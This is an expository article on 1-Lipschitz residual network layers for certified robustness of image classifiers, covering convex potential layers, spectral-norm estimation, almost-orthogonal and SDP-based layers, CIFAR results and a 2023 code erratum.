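A network can be 1-Lipschitz even if some of its steps are not. In *Dynamical systems' based neural networks* (2022), Celledoni, Murari and colleagues alternate steps that may expand distances with steps that contract them. For example, the flow of an expansive field with $\lambda = 0.5$ for one unit of time, followed by the flow of a contractive field with $\lambda = -0.5$ for another, has a combined Lipschitz bound of $e^{0.5} \times e^{-0.5} = 1$.

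When a contractive Euler step offsets an expansive one, the Lipschitz bound has to account for the discretization. Let the contractive step be $x - A^\top\sigma(Ax + b)$, where $A$ is an orthogonal matrix and the activation has slope 1 for positive inputs and 0.5 for negative ones. The eigenvalues of the step's Jacobian lie between 0 and 0.5, so the step at least halves every distance. The next block can then be any $x + f(x)$ with Lip(f) at most 1, since it at most doubles distances and the two blocks together are 1-Lipschitz.

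The branch $f$ needs no special form here, unlike in a design where every step has to be non-expansive. But where the expansive step does not expand a difference between inputs, the pair of steps shrinks that difference. If the contractive step halved its input, the pair would be an equally weighted average of the skip path and a 1-Lipschitz branch, and would shrink differences as such averages do. Any advantage has to come from a contraction that depends on the input and that training can adapt to the expansive step.

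### Stability claims without a certificate

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, replaces the stack of blocks with a numerical solver that follows a learned field up to a fixed time. Some researchers reported that such networks resist attacks, and that certain solvers or fields improve this resistance. Meunier and colleagues cite two such papers from 2020, one on implicit Euler skip connections and one on stabilized neural ODEs. Both papers argued that numerical stability makes gradient-based attacks harder to compute, but neither gave a provable guarantee.

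The usual attacks follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. If the ODE solver makes that gradient inaccurate or uninformative, the attack fails even when a small perturbation would flip the prediction, and an attacker who estimates the gradient differently may still find one. Researchers call such gradients obfuscated. Huang, Yu and colleagues suggest this explanation in the title of their paper, "Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized Neural ODEs Might Be from Obfuscated Gradients". A certificate from a Lipschitz bound avoids the problem because it does not depend on any attack.

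A property proved for the exact flow may not hold for the numerical solution if the solver's steps have no guarantee. *Neural Contractive Dynamical Systems* (2024) describes networks that learn robot movements from demonstrations and have a flow that is contractive by construction. Its experimental results were still sensitive to the choice of numerical method.

Other defences, also described by Ehrhardt and colleagues, place a stable equilibrium in the flow so that nearby starting points converge to it. Local stability ensures this convergence only within some neighbourhood of the equilibrium. To certify an image at radius 36/255, one would also have to prove that the whole ball of that radius around the image lies inside the neighbourhood, and that the region the ball converges to has a single label.

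Experiments with non-expansive networks also give only empirical evidence of robustness unless they come with certificates. Ehrhardt and colleagues trained a non-expansive network and an unconstrained residual network on 30,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothes. Both reached 88% to 89% accuracy on 1,000 test images, and the non-expansive network kept more of its accuracy under adversarial attack. The researchers expect a larger loss of clean accuracy on harder datasets, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

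### Reconstructing images

Non-expansive flows also matter outside classification, when a network recovers an image from a blurred or noisy measurement. The plug-and-play method alternates between moving the current image slightly closer to agreement with the measurement and applying a learned denoiser to make it look more like a natural photograph. With an unconstrained denoiser, the images can diverge as the method iterates.

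Averaged operators remove this risk. Sherry and colleagues proved that an Euler step on their field, taken at a fraction $\beta < 1$ of the largest allowed size, is a weighted average of a 1-Lipschitz map, with weight $\beta$, and the identity, with weight $1 - \beta$. Since compositions of averaged operators are averaged, the whole denoiser is too. The step towards the measurement is also averaged if it is short enough, so the iteration converges whenever it has a fixed point.

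On photographs with strong noise, the non-expansive denoiser performed about as well as DnCNN, a standard unconstrained network with 670,531 parameters, almost twice as many as the non-expansive denoiser has. When Sherry and colleagues repeatedly applied each network to its own output, DnCNN diverged and the non-expansive network converged. In a deblurring test, the plug-and-play iteration with their denoiser also converged, as the theory predicts. The theorem guarantees convergence but does not bound the distance between the limit and the true image.

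Ehrhardt and colleagues study the role of the Lipschitz constant itself on a problem small enough to draw. Points on a curve in the plane pass through the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 1 \\ 1 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

and pick up noise, and the task is to recover the original points. The matrix has eigenvalues 2.25 and 0.25, so inverting it multiplies noise in one direction by 4. A standard remedy, Tikhonov regularization, replaces the inverse with a more stable linear map. They tuned it on training data and called the Lipschitz constant of the best map $L^*$. Even that map could not recover the curved shape.

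Ehrhardt and colleagues then trained networks that pad the two coordinates with zeros to ten, apply five non-expansive blocks, and multiply the output by a learned number between $-L$ and $L$, which caps the Lipschitz constant at $L$. With caps of $L^*$ and $3L^*$, the networks reconstructed the points better than any of the linear maps. A linear map with constant $3L^*$ amplified the noise badly, but the network with the same cap did not. They suggest that the network's true constant may lie below its cap, since the blocks only guarantee an upper bound.

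## Convex potential layers

An explicit Euler step along the gradient of a convex function is 1-Lipschitz if the step is short enough. Meunier and colleagues turned this fact into the convex potential layer (CPL), which maps an input $x$ to

$$z = x - \frac{2}{\|W\|^2}\,W^\top\sigma(Wx + b)$$

Here $W$ is a weight matrix, $b$ is a bias vector and $\sigma$ is a slope-restricted elementwise activation such as ReLU. The skip connection has coefficient 1. The layer is 1-Lipschitz for every nonzero $W$ and every $b$, so an ordinary optimizer can train the weights without constraints.

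### From a convex function to a layer

The layer starts from a function $f$ that assigns a single number to each input:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \varphi(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The vectors $w_1, \dots, w_k$ are the rows of $W$, and $\varphi$ is a convex function of one variable. Each term is convex because it applies a convex function to a linear one, so their sum is also convex. The sum is the simplest case of an input convex neural network, a network whose output is a convex function of its input.

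By the chain rule, the gradient of term $i$ is $\varphi'(w_i \cdot x + b_i)\,w_i$. Adding up the terms gives

$$\nabla f(x) = W^\top \sigma(Wx + b), \qquad \sigma = \varphi'$$

For ReLU, the matching $\varphi(a)$ is $a^2/2$ for positive $a$ and zero otherwise. The gradient is a two-layer residual branch whose second weight matrix is the transpose of the first, so it has half as many weights as an ordinary branch of the same size.

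One can also choose a nondecreasing activation $\sigma$ first. Its integral $\varphi$ is convex, so one never has to compute the potential.

The longest step that keeps the layer 1-Lipschitz depends on how fast the gradient changes. Multiplying by $W$ stretches a distance by at most $\|W\|$, the activation doesn't stretch it, and multiplying by $W^\top$ stretches it by at most $\|W\|$ again. The gradient is therefore $\|W\|^2$-Lipschitz, and the limit of $2/L$ on the step becomes $2/\|W\|^2$.

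### Why the step is safe

Take two inputs with difference $d$, and let $\Delta\sigma$ be the difference between the two activation vectors. Slope restriction means that each entry of $\Delta\sigma$ is between 0 and 1 times the matching entry of $Wd$. The product of the two entries is then at least the square of the entry of $\Delta\sigma$. Summing over the entries gives $\langle Wd, \Delta\sigma\rangle \ge \|\Delta\sigma\|^2$, and therefore

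$$\langle d, W^\top\Delta\sigma\rangle = \langle Wd, \Delta\sigma\rangle \ge \|\Delta\sigma\|^2 \ge \frac{1}{\|W\|^2}\|W^\top\Delta\sigma\|^2$$

The field $-W^\top\sigma(Wx + b)$ therefore satisfies the inequality that Sherry and colleagues require, with $\nu = 1/\|W\|^2$, and their limit on the explicit Euler step size, $h \le 2\nu$, becomes $h \le 2/\|W\|^2$. Meunier and colleagues prove the result for any convex function with an $L$-Lipschitz gradient, using a general inequality from convex analysis instead of the entry-by-entry argument. In *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) state it for any non-decreasing 1-Lipschitz activation and any step size from 0 to $2/\|W\|^2$.

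Eigenvalues give a shorter proof. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix whose entries are the ratios between the entries of $\Delta\sigma$ and those of $Wd$, all between 0 and 1. The difference between the layer's two outputs is then exactly

$$(I - hW^\top D W)\,d$$

If $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the activation's slopes at an input, the layer's Jacobian there is $I - hW^\top D W$. The matrix $W^\top D W$ is symmetric and its eigenvalues lie between 0 and $\|W\|^2$, so those of the Jacobian lie between $1 - h\|W\|^2$ and 1. For $h = 2/\|W\|^2$, they lie between −1 and 1. A symmetric matrix stretches no vector by more than its largest absolute eigenvalue, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz.

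The branch of a CPL can have a Lipschitz constant of 2, in which case the quick bound 1 + Lip(f) is 3. For twelve such layers, the quick bound is $3^{12} = 531{,}441$, while the true constant is at most 1.

### Two worked examples

Let $W$ be the single row $(3, 4)$, with ReLU and no bias. Its norm is 5, so the step is 2/25 = 0.08. For the input $x = (1, 1)$, $Wx = 7$ and ReLU leaves the 7 unchanged. Multiplying by $W^\top$ gives $(21, 28)$, and the step scales this to $(1.68, 2.24)$. The output is

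$$z = (1, 1) - (1.68,\ 2.24) = (-0.68,\ -1.24)$$

The layer reflects $x$ across the line $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 0$, so $x$ and $z$ both have length $\sqrt{2}$. An input on the other side of the line, such as $(-1, -1)$, makes $Wx$ negative, so ReLU outputs zero and the input passes through unchanged. The layer therefore folds the plane along the line. It maps both $(1, 1)$ and $(-0.68, -1.24)$ to $(-0.68, -1.24)$, so it has no inverse, unlike the blocks of an i-ResNet.

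A step of 0.04, half the full step, would send $(1, 1)$ to $(0.16, -0.12)$, which lies on the line and has length 0.2. This output is the equal average of the input and its reflection, so the half step has the drawback of all averaged blocks. The full step preserves length because it moves the input past the line to its mirror image.

With a single row, no bias and ReLU, the layer is the Householder activation that Singla and colleagues had proposed as a replacement for MinMax, as Meunier and colleagues point out. With more rows, the layer usually shrinks some directions. Take $W = \mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$, whose norm is 2, so the step is 0.5. If both units are active, the Jacobian is

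$$I - 0.5\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The layer maps the input $(1, 1)$ to $(-1, 0.5)$, flipping the sign of the first coordinate and halving the second. If both units are inactive, the input passes through unchanged.

When all units are active, the layer multiplies a singular vector of $W$ with singular value $s$ by $1 - 2(s/\|W\|)^2$. Ordinary spectral normalization, which uses $W/\|W\|$ as the weight matrix, multiplies the vector's length by $s/\|W\|$.

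| $s/\|W\|$ | Spectral normalization | Convex potential layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.62 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

Spectral normalization shrinks inputs almost to zero along directions with small singular values, while a CPL leaves them nearly unchanged because the skip path carries them. The CPL shrinks inputs most along directions whose singular value is about 0.7 of the largest. In *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023) call the CPL the "residual version" of spectral normalization and expect it to suffer less from vanishing gradients. Both methods scale every unit using only $\|W\|$, and other scaling matrices can do better.

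### Which activations are allowed

The proofs use both the upper and lower bounds on the activation's slope. If a slope could exceed 1, the step of $2/\|W\|^2$ might be too long. If a slope could be negative, the branch would push some pairs of inputs apart. For example, with scalar inputs, $W = 1$, no bias and the absolute value as the activation, the layer is $x - 2|x|$, which equals $3x$ for negative $x$ and stretches distances there by a factor of 3. With ReLU, the same layer is $x - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = -|x|$, which is 1-Lipschitz.

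MinMax fails for the same reason. When it swaps a pair of numbers, its Jacobian is

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix $P$ has eigenvalues 1 and −1, and $(1, -1)$ is an eigenvector for −1. With $W = I$, the step is 2 and the layer's Jacobian is $I - 2P$, which multiplies $(1, -1)$ by 3. For example, the layer maps the inputs $(2, 1)$ and $(3, 0)$ to $(0, -3)$ and $(3, -6)$, which are three times as far apart. Araujo and colleagues note that their proof of the 1-Lipschitz property relies on slope restriction, so it does not cover GroupSort, which includes MinMax.

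MinMax can still appear between two CPLs, where it is just another 1-Lipschitz map. It is also a CPL itself. With $W = (1, -1)$, ReLU and no bias, the step is 1 and the layer sends $(a, b)$ to

$$\big(a - \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b),\;\; b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)\big)$$

which is the smaller number followed by the larger. This form has one ReLU, which both outputs share, and the proof gives it the exact constant of 1. Pauli and colleagues had rewritten MinMax with two separate ReLUs, for which LipSDP could prove only √2.

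### Computing the step

The only expensive quantity in the layer is $\|W\|$, which changes whenever the weights do. Meunier and colleagues estimate it by power iteration, and each layer stores a vector $u$ from one training step to the next. A forward pass has three stages:

1. Compute $v = Wu$ and scale it to length 1, then compute $W^\top v$, scale it to length 1 and store it as the new $u$.
2. Estimate the norm as the inner product of $Wu$ and $v$, and set $h$ to 2 divided by its square.
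3. Return $x - hW^\top\sigma(Wx + b)$.

In an image network, $W$ is a convolution and $W^\top$ is the matching transposed convolution, both standard operations in deep learning libraries. One round of power iteration per training step is enough, since 100 rounds usually reach convergence and a typical training run has about 200,000 steps. The alternatives require more computation. According to Araujo and colleagues, the Cayley transform requires a matrix inverse, and skew orthogonal convolutions use 6 to 12 convolutions in place of each one, in both training and inference.

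For certification, Meunier and colleagues run 100 rounds of power iteration per layer, which they need to do only once because the weights no longer change. Too few rounds underestimate the norm, which makes the step too long. For example, let $W = \mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$ again, with starting vector $u = (0.8, 0.6)$.

| Rounds | Estimated norm | Step | Largest stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.905 | 0.551 | 1.204 |
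| 2 | 1.993 | 0.503 | 1.013 |
| 3 | 1.9996 | 0.5002 | 1.0008 |
| Exact norm | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

After one round, the estimate is about 5% too low and the layer can stretch distances by 20%. If the estimate is $r$ times the true norm, with $r < 1$, the layer can stretch distances by a factor of up to $2/r^2 - 1$. An estimate that is 1% too low therefore allows a stretch of 1.04, whereas the same error in spectral normalization allows only 1.01. With a 1% error in each of twelve CPLs, the bound grows to about 1.6, and a certificate issued for radius 36/255 (about 0.141) would be valid only up to about 0.088.

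One hundred rounds should make this error tiny but don't guarantee that it is zero. Brau and colleagues recommend Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It repeatedly replaces $W$ with $W^\top W$, which squares the singular values, then takes the Frobenius norm and undoes the squaring with a root. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared singular values, so it is never below the largest one. For $\mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$, the successive estimates are 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001.

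Overestimating the spectral norm of $W$ keeps the certificate valid, since the layer is also 1-Lipschitz with any shorter step, but it makes the layer shrink distances more. If the estimate is 10% too high, the layer multiplies the direction that $W$ stretches most by −0.65 instead of −1. Meunier and colleagues chose power iteration over upper bounds that take less computation because a loose bound would make the layer contract too much.

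Errors in certification code have produced false guarantees. Brau and colleagues describe a formal verification project that found exploitable flaws in the reference code of GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz-based method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test set of handwritten digits at radius 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on a larger share of the test set.

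### Changing channels and resolution

The output of a CPL always has the same size as its input, because the skip path carries $x$ unchanged. $W$ can have any number of rows, so the branch can be wider or narrower than the skip path. A classifier usually increases the number of channels, reduces the resolution and ends with one number per class, so it needs other 1-Lipschitz operations between the CPLs.

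Meunier and colleagues add channels by appending zeros. This preserves every distance, and the next layer can write into the empty channels. They remove dimensions by keeping only the first part of the output. Dropping coordinates never increases a distance, but it erases any difference between two images that lies entirely in the dropped part, so training has to put the useful information in the part that remains.

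Pooling can also reduce the resolution. Max pooling over separate blocks is 1-Lipschitz without rescaling. Averaging over blocks of four pixels at least halves the norm of the difference between two inputs, so the result can be doubled and the layer remains 1-Lipschitz. Differences that cancel within a block are still lost.

The networks in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) also append zero channels when they need more channels and keep only the first few when they need fewer. To reduce resolution, they rearrange pixels into channels. For example, splitting each channel into four, one for each position in a 2 × 2 block, turns a 32 × 32 image with 3 channels into a 16 × 16 image with 12. This only moves the 3,072 values, so it preserves every distance.

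### Results on CIFAR

Meunier and colleagues tested the layer in 2021 and 2022 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used networks of four sizes, from S to XL, each made of convolutional CPLs followed by fully connected ones. They trained for 200 epochs with Adam and a loss that penalizes margins below 0.7. In a 1-Lipschitz network, that margin corresponds to a certified radius of about 0.49. They report averages over three runs but not the spread between them.

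For comparison, Meunier and colleagues retrained Cayley networks and skew orthogonal networks with 10 and 20 layers. The retrained networks did slightly better than the original papers had reported, so the baselines were not weak. For example, the 20-layer skew orthogonal network reached 62.7% certified accuracy at radius 36/255 on CIFAR-10, compared with 61.92% in Singla and Feizi's paper. The table gives accuracies in percent on CIFAR-10.

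| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL, smallest | 75.6 | 62.3 | 46.9 | 32.2 | 21.9 |
| CPL, largest | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 | 163 |
| Cayley | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 | 30.8 |
| Skew orthogonal, 10 layers | 77.6 | 62.0 | 45.0 | 29.5 | 33.4 |
| Skew orthogonal, 20 layers | 78.0 | 62.7 | 46.0 | 30.3 | 52.2 |

The largest CPL network had the best results in every accuracy column. It beat the 20-layer skew orthogonal network by 1.7 points at radius 36/255 and 2.7 points at 108/255, but it took three times as long to train and had 236 million parameters against 27 million, according to Araujo and colleagues. The smallest CPL network trained fastest of all and was within half a point of the 20-layer network at 36/255, although its clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower.

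A 20-layer skew orthogonal network with the improvements of Singla and colleagues reached 62.6%, 48.7% and 36.0% certified accuracy at the three radii, 1.8 points behind the largest CPL network at the smallest radius and 3 points ahead at the largest. Meunier and colleagues copied these figures from the paper by Singla and colleagues because the code was not yet public.

On CIFAR-100, the skew orthogonal networks were ahead. Every network in this comparison used the last layer of Singla and colleagues.

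| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL, smallest | 44.0 | 29.9 | 19.1 | 11.0 | 22.4 |
| CPL, largest | 47.8 | 33.4 | 20.9 | 12.6 | 164 |
| Cayley | 43.3 | 29.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 | 31.3 |
| Skew orthogonal, 10 layers | 48.2 | 34.3 | 22.7 | 14.0 | 33.8 |
| Skew orthogonal, 20 layers | 48.3 | 34.4 | 22.7 | 14.2 | 52.7 |

Many of these differences are about as large as the effect of ordinary tuning. Reducing the batch size from 256 to 64 raised the smallest CPL network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.9 points and its certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by 0.6 points, but doubled its training time. Increasing the margin in the loss lowered clean accuracy but preserved more robustness at large radii. The results show that a 1-Lipschitz residual layer could compete with orthogonal convolutions, but not that it was better.

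Later networks did much better at the larger radii. Araujo and colleagues list a 2022 network of almost orthogonal layers that certified 49.0% of CIFAR-10 at 108/255, compared with 33.0% for the largest CPL network. In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) tested many of the designs for memory use, speed and certified robustness. Brau and colleagues cite that comparison as evidence that a residual term improves performance. They do not rank the layers themselves, because the best choice depends on the memory, the computing budget and the target radius.

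### The gap between attacks and certificates

The CPL networks compared much better with skew orthogonal networks under attack than in certified accuracy. Meunier and colleagues attacked each network with ten gradient steps per image. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.8, the smallest CPL network was more than 10 points more accurate than the 10-layer skew orthogonal network. On CIFAR-100 at radius 0.6, it led by about 10 points. The certified accuracies of these two networks differ by less than 3 points on CIFAR-10 at all three radii, and the skew orthogonal network is ahead on CIFAR-100.

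Meunier and colleagues suggest that the true Lipschitz constant of a CPL network is below 1. The bound of 1 for a CPL is only an upper limit, whereas orthogonal layers preserve lengths exactly. The layer with $W = \mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$ shows how a network's constant could fall below 1, since it halves differences in the second coordinate when both units are active. If such a difference separates two classes, the certified radius is smaller than the distance an attacker has to cover.

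This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. The ten-step gradient attack was also fairly weak, and a stronger one might have narrowed the gap. Trockman and Kolter had searched for large local Lipschitz constants near test images in their own networks, and the same search on the CPL networks would have shown how far below 1 their local constants were.

### Fixing the step size

Meunier and colleagues also trained networks with a fixed step $h$ in place of $2/\|W\|^2$, without limiting the size of the weights. The table gives percent accuracy on clean images and under attack at radius 36/255.

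| Step $h$ | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 85.10 | 61.45 |
| 0.1 | 82.23 | 62.99 |
| 0.01 | 78.53 | 60.98 |

Fixing the step at $h = 1$ removed the guarantee but gave clean accuracy 6.6 points higher than that of the largest CPL network. None of the fixed-step networks withstood the attack on more than 63% of the images, while the largest CPL network has certificates for 64.4%, which no attack of that size can break.

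The eigenvalue proof gives a Lipschitz bound for these networks, although Meunier and colleagues write that they could not compute certified accuracy because the Lipschitz constant is unknown. The Jacobian of a layer with step $h$ has eigenvalues between $1 - h\|W\|^2$ and 1, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most the larger of 1 and $h\|W\|^2 - 1$. At $h = 1$, a layer with $\|W\| = 3$ could stretch distances by a factor of 8, and the product bound for a stack of such layers would be useless. At $h = 0.01$, a layer stays 1-Lipschitz until $\|W\|$ exceeds about 14.1, so the network with this step may have qualified for certificates, but Meunier and colleagues did not report the norms of its weights.

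## One matrix inequality behind many 1-Lipschitz residual layers

A convex potential layer gives every hidden unit the same step, $2/\|W\|^2$, so the direction that $W$ stretches most limits all the others. Araujo and colleagues showed that each unit can have a step of its own, and that a single matrix inequality decides which steps are safe. They write $W$ where Meunier and colleagues write $W^\top$, so each hidden unit is now a column of $W$:

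$$h(x) = x - 2WT^{-1}\sigma(W^\top x + b)$$

$T$ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, and unit $i$ takes the step $2/T_{ii}$. The theorem requires

$$W^\top W \preceq T$$

where $A \preceq B$ means that $v^\top A v \le v^\top B v$ for every vector $v$. If the condition holds, $h$ is 1-Lipschitz for any slope-restricted $\sigma$, and so is the linear layer $g(x) = WT^{-1/2}x + b$.

The condition comes from LipSDP, which researchers solve numerically. Araujo and colleagues solved the inequality by hand for a single layer, giving a formula for $T$ that is fast enough to use at every training step, unlike a numerical solver.

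### The proof

For the linear layer, take an input difference $d$ and set $u = T^{-1/2}d$. Then $\|WT^{-1/2}d\|^2 = u^\top W^\top W u \le u^\top T u = \|d\|^2$.

The residual layer also needs the slope restriction. Let $\Delta\sigma$ again be the difference between the two activation vectors. As in the proof for convex potential layers, the product of each entry of $\Delta\sigma$ with the matching entry of $W^\top d$ is at least the square of the entry of $\Delta\sigma$. Dividing each of these inequalities by $T_{ii}$ and adding them up gives the quadratic constraint

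$$\langle W^\top d,\; T^{-1}\Delta\sigma\rangle \;\ge\; \langle \Delta\sigma,\; T^{-1}\Delta\sigma\rangle$$

Now write $s = T^{-1}\Delta\sigma$ and expand the squared distance between the two outputs:

$$\|d - 2Ws\|^2 = \|d\|^2 - 4\langle W^\top d, s\rangle + 4\,s^\top W^\top W s$$

The matrix inequality bounds the last term above by $4\,s^\top T s = 4\langle \Delta\sigma, T^{-1}\Delta\sigma\rangle$. The quadratic constraint implies that the middle term subtracts at least this much, so the outputs are no farther apart than the inputs.

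The weights $1/T_{ii}$ are what the proof adds to the argument for convex potential layers. They also explain why $T$ has to be diagonal, since slope restriction says something about each entry separately and nothing about mixtures of entries. Fazlyab and colleagues allowed more general matrices in the original LipSDP, and Pauli and colleagues note that the lemma behind this is incorrect. A small case shows the damage. Let

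$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T = W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The inequality holds with equality, but $T$ is not diagonal. With ReLU, no bias and only the second unit active, the layer's Jacobian is $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$, which stretches some differences between inputs by a factor of $1 + \sqrt{2} \approx 2.41$.

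### Four choices of T

Each way of satisfying the inequality gives one linear layer and one residual layer.

| Choice of $T$ | Linear layer | Residual layer |
|---|---|---|
| Squared spectral norm of $W$, times $I$ | Spectral normalization | Convex potential layer |
| $I$, with $W$ constrained so that $W^\top W = I$ | Orthogonal layer | Residual orthogonal layer |
| Row sums of the absolute values in $W^\top W$ | Almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) | Residual AOL |
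| Row sums with learned weights | Weighted AOL | SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) |

The first row holds because $v^\top W^\top W v \le \|W\|^2\|v\|^2$ for every vector $v$. In the second row the inequality is an equality, and the residual layer is $x - 2W\sigma(W^\top x + b)$. With ReLU, its Jacobian is $I - 2W_aW_a^\top$, where $W_a$ contains the columns of the active units. Those columns are orthonormal, so the Jacobian is a reflection that reverses the active directions and leaves directions perpendicular to them unchanged. The layer therefore preserves the length of every gradient, even with a skip path at full weight. However, the constraint on $W$ requires one of the computationally intensive orthogonal constructions and allows no more hidden units than inputs.

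Prach and Lampert proposed the third choice in 2022, in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*. Write $M = W^\top W$, whose entries are the inner products between the columns of $W$. The AOL scaling is

$$T_{ii} = \sum_j |M_{ij}|$$

It satisfies the inequality because

$$v^\top(T - M)v = \sum_{i<j}\Big(|M_{ij}|(v_i^2 + v_j^2) - 2M_{ij}v_iv_j\Big) \ge 0$$

and each bracket is non-negative since $2|v_iv_j| \le v_i^2 + v_j^2$. If the columns of $W$ are perpendicular, the off-diagonal entries of $M$ vanish, and AOL divides each column by its own length. The scaled matrix is then exactly orthogonal in its columns. Columns that overlap get a larger $T_{ii}$ and shrink below length 1, so training has a reason to keep them apart.

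A matrix is diagonally dominant if each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Araujo and colleagues showed that, among all diagonal $T$ for which $T - M$ is diagonally dominant, AOL's has the smallest entries, so its scaled columns come closest to length 1. A better $T$ may exist outside this class, because $T - M$ can be positive semidefinite without being diagonally dominant. Finding the best $T$ requires solving a convex program, which they consider feasible only for toy examples.

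### SDP-based Lipschitz layers

SLL generalizes the row sums with one positive weight $q_i$ per hidden unit:

$$T_{ii} = \sum_j |M_{ij}|\,\frac{q_j}{q_i}$$

The proof uses the Gershgorin circle theorem, which states that every eigenvalue of a square matrix differs from some diagonal entry by at most the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. Let $Q$ be the diagonal matrix with entries $1/q_i$. The matrix $Q(T - M)Q^{-1}$ has the same eigenvalues as $T - M$, and with this $T$ it is diagonally dominant with a non-negative diagonal. Its eigenvalues are therefore non-negative, so $M \preceq T$. Setting every $q_i$ to 1 gives AOL's scaling again.

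Consider $W = \mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$ once more. Here $M = \mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$ has no off-diagonal entries, so $T = \mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$ whatever the weights. When both units are active, the convex potential layer has the Jacobian $\mathrm{diag}(-1, 0.5)$, and SLL has

$$I - 2WT^{-1}W^\top = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The input $(1, 1)$ now maps to $(-1, -1)$, which has the same length. The second unit has a small column, so its step can be 2, four times the largest step possible for the first unit.

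Row sums also have an advantage in certification because they are given by an exact formula, so the certificate does not depend on whether power iteration has converged.

They can, however, be worse than the spectral norm. Take three columns of length 1 whose inner products are 0.4, 0.4 and −0.4:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.4 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 1 & -0.4 \\ 0.4 & -0.4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of $M$ are 1.4, 1.4 and 0.2, so the convex potential layer uses $T = 1.4\,I$. The absolute values in each row sum to 1.8, so AOL's scaling gives $T = 1.8\,I$. With all units active, the two layers act on the three singular directions as follows.

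| Eigenvalue of $M$ | Factor with $T = 1.4\,I$ | Factor with $T = 1.8\,I$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −1 | −0.56 |
| 1.4 | −1 | −0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

The convex potential layer preserves length along two directions in which the row-sum layer shrinks vectors to 56% of their length. The row sums use 0.4 in place of −0.4, and if all three off-diagonal entries were positive, the largest eigenvalue would be 1.8. Learned weights do not help in this example. The sum of the three entries of $T$ contains each ratio $q_j/q_i$ together with its inverse, and a positive number plus its inverse is at least 2, so the average entry of $T$ is at least 1.8.

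### What the learned weights can change

Araujo and colleagues expected the weights $q$ to make the layer more expressive. For ReLU, which is what they used, they don't. ReLU satisfies $\mathrm{ReLU}(ca) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ for positive $c$, so with $V = WT^{-1/2}$ the residual layer becomes

$$h(x) = x - 2V\,\mathrm{ReLU}(V^\top x + T^{-1/2}b)$$

and the condition $W^\top W \preceq T$ becomes $\|V\| \le 1$. If $\|V\| = 1$, this is the convex potential layer with $V$ as its weight matrix. If $\|V\|$ is smaller, it is a convex potential layer with a shorter step than the maximum. Every ReLU layer that the theorem covers is therefore a convex potential layer, possibly with a shortened step.

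The weights $q_i$ also give no layers beyond those available with plain row sums. Column $i$ of $V$ is column $i$ of $W$ times $\sqrt{q_i/\sum_j q_j|M_{ij}|}$. Multiplying column $i$ of $W$ by $q_i$ and then applying AOL's unweighted scaling gives the same $V$, and changing the bias can make up any remaining difference.

So with ReLU and free weights, the older layers can compute every function that SLL can. SLL cannot represent some convex potential layers, including the one in the three-column example. Any advantage of SLL has to come from training, since the same gradient step on $W$ changes the layer differently under a different $T$. This effect could well be large, but the published results include no run with the $q_i$ fixed at 1 that would isolate it.

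### Results and the 2023 erratum

Araujo and colleagues reused the four network sizes of Meunier and colleagues. The largest has 120 convolutional and 15 fully connected layers and took 105 seconds per epoch to train, about a third less than the convex potential network of the same size. They initially reported 65.8% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 and claimed the highest certified accuracy at every radius.

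Then Kai Hu, the first author of *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, emailed them about a fault in the code. Dividing by a very small $q_i$ makes training unstable, so the code had added $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ to the denominator:

$$T_{ii} = \sum_j |M_{ij}|\,\frac{q_j}{q_i + \varepsilon}$$

This multiplies $T_{ii}$ by $q_i/(q_i + \varepsilon)$, which is below 1, so the step is too long and the layer is no longer 1-Lipschitz. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the error is about one part in a million when $q_i$ is near 1, but $T_{ii}$ is halved when $q_i = 10^{-6}$. A layer with a single column of length 1 would then multiply differences along that column by −3 when the unit is active.

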